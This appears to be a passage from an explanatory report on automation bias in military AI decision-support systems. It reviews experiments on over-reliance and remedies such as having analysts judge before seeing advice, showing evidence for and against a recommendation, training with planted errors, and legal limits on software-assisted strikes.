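These differences probably arose because some explanations helped people check the advice and others did not. The West Point cadets could compare an aircraft's tail with a guide. The narratives in the language-model experiment mostly relied on facts that participants could already see in the table, so they gave reasons to agree with the prediction but no new way to check it. In the munitions factory case, the officer would have something to investigate only if the explanation mentioned the fire crews.

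Explanations have the most room to help on tasks that are neither very easy nor very hard, where people know enough to recognise a mistake once something directs their attention to it. The Australian trainees had an easy task, so they trusted what they saw and had little use for labels. On a hard task, an officer who has no way to judge whether a man is a militant can't use an explanation to correct the system and may find it convincing.

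Time pressure makes checking less likely. Military experiments have mostly used time limits on simple tasks, such as recognising an aircraft. Participants in the language-model experiment had no time limit, and the explanations still did not make them more accurate.

Expertise is harder to assess because studies define it differently. In two online experiments on choosing films to produce, Hood made some participants feel like experts by giving them tips that helped them pass a quiz. Participants who did not feel like experts accepted more of the AI's recommendations when the format changed between practice and the real task, for example from words to percentages. The effect was weak in the first experiment but appeared again in the second. If it also occurs in armed forces, redesigning a screen could make new staff defer more to the AI while the new screen is still unfamiliar.

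People who know a little about AI may be more prone to automation bias than people who know nothing about it. Kahn and colleagues cite their earlier survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, in which automation bias followed a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, where people with slight knowledge are overconfident. A one-day course on AI could therefore make officers more willing to accept bad advice, even if a longer course would make them less willing.

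The Israeli experiments suggest that high stakes make people wary of machines, but no experiment can reproduce those stakes. The West Point cadets received a little course credit for finishing the survey, whatever they decided. An officer in a war may care far more about avoiding a mistake, but pressure to produce targets could outweigh the caution people show in a survey.

Experiments also give participants far more bad advice than a good system would. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate software than with software whose accuracy varied. In the West Point study, the advice was right or wrong at random, so participants were reminded to be careful far more often than an officer who sees one bad recommendation in 500. Existing experiments may therefore underestimate automation bias among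 users of highly accurate systems, which are the ones armies would most like to buy.

### Making people judge first

One remedy is to hide the advice until the user has recorded a judgement. An analyst would decide whether the truck looked like a launcher before seeing the detector's label, and the software would then highlight any disagreement. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues at Harvard tested several designs of this general kind, which make people think before accepting advice, with 199 people. The designs reduced over-reliance more than ordinary explanations did. However, participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that worked best, so armies that let users choose between products may reject the safer one.

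A more recent review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that the most effective designs encourage people to question advice and verify it independently. In their own study, both groups judged each aircraft before receiving advice. This may have kept automation bias low, but the study can't show that because no group saw the advice first.

The method suits photographs better than lists of people, because an analyst can form an opinion about a truck but can't independently pick out suspects from the phone records of a whole population. It also takes time. Marusich and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Bo and others in which permanent disclaimers tended to improve appropriate reliance, while other measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. An army could limit the delay by hiding the advice in only a random sample of cases, perhaps one in twenty. This would keep analysts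 in practice and record how often they disagreed with the system.

### Letting users choose the level of detail

In another of Hood's experiments, 124 current and former business analysts and editors from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency counted errors in text with an AI's help. Half could choose between a simple recommendation and the detailed table, and the others were assigned one. About 68% of those with a choice picked the simple version. People with a choice did about as well as people assigned the detailed table, whichever version they picked.

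Hood concludes that having a choice may matter more than the amount of detail, but the dropout rates make this uncertain. About 55 of the 62 people with a choice finished, compared with 28 of the 62 without one. The difference suggests that people value having a choice, but it also means the accuracy results compare most of one group with less than half of the other. Those who finished without a choice may have been unusually patient.

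Letting users choose how much detail an explanation shows is risky in targeting. If most people prefer less detail, a busy officer may hide the age of the evidence or the estimate of civilian deaths. A safer design would always show a few essential facts and let users add more.

### Presenting evidence for and against

A language model asked to justify its recommendation usually gives reasons to agree with it. In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision-support systems should instead present evidence for and against each possibility and let users weigh it. For a truck identified as a possible launcher, a display might show that a radio signal matches a launch unit, but also that fuel tankers are the same length and no launch tubes are visible. This would give an officer at least one doubt to investigate.

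None of the military experiments described above tested such a display. It would take longer to read, and if the software produced an objection to every target, officers might learn to ignore them all. It could also miss the most important objection, because a planner that doesn't represent the hospital can't list damage to the hospital as evidence against option A. Leaving out the recommendation may also be a mistake, since people in the experiments by Gegoff and colleagues used information better when a recommendation came with it.

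### Training with planted errors

Training is attractive because it doesn't depend on a supplier's software, but warnings alone could do harm. The Australian trainees knew that labels might be wrong and seem to have ignored the right ones too. If a course in scepticism reduced acceptance of right recommendations from 80% to 60% and of wrong ones from 40% to 20%, wrong approvals in the example of 1,000 recommendations would fall from 40 to 20, but officers would reject another 180 right recommendations. The course would be worthwhile only for a commander who considered a wrong approval more than nine times as bad as a wrong rejection.

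A better course would teach people to tell the two apart. Officers could practise on old cases with known outcomes, some with planted errors, and learn after each one whether they were right. The course could also teach the after-action review, since it helped people find more of an agent's flaws. The errors should include the kinds that matter most, such as an outdated label or a plan that depends on harming civilians. Some sessions should contain very few errors, because staying alert for rare mistakes is a different skill from finding common ones.

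Airports already test screeners on duty by using software to insert images of fictional weapons into X-rays of luggage. An army could similarly plant false targets in the files that staff review, provided that the software removed them before anyone could order a strike. The army could then measure how often each unit accepts wrong advice, and use good recommendations with known outcomes to measure how often it accepts correct advice. Commanders would have to avoid punishing staff for the results, or staff would protect themselves by rejecting everything that looked like a test.

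These remedies all try to improve the user's judgement, but Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany discuss a legal rule that would limit the damage when judgement fails. Under such a rule, strikes that rely on decision-support software could be presumed unlawful if the expected civilian harm exceeded a fixed threshold, or allowed only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that high-value targets would be hard to define and that the rule might encourage defenders to hide among civilians. Applying the threshold would also require an estimate of civilian harm, which may come from the same software.
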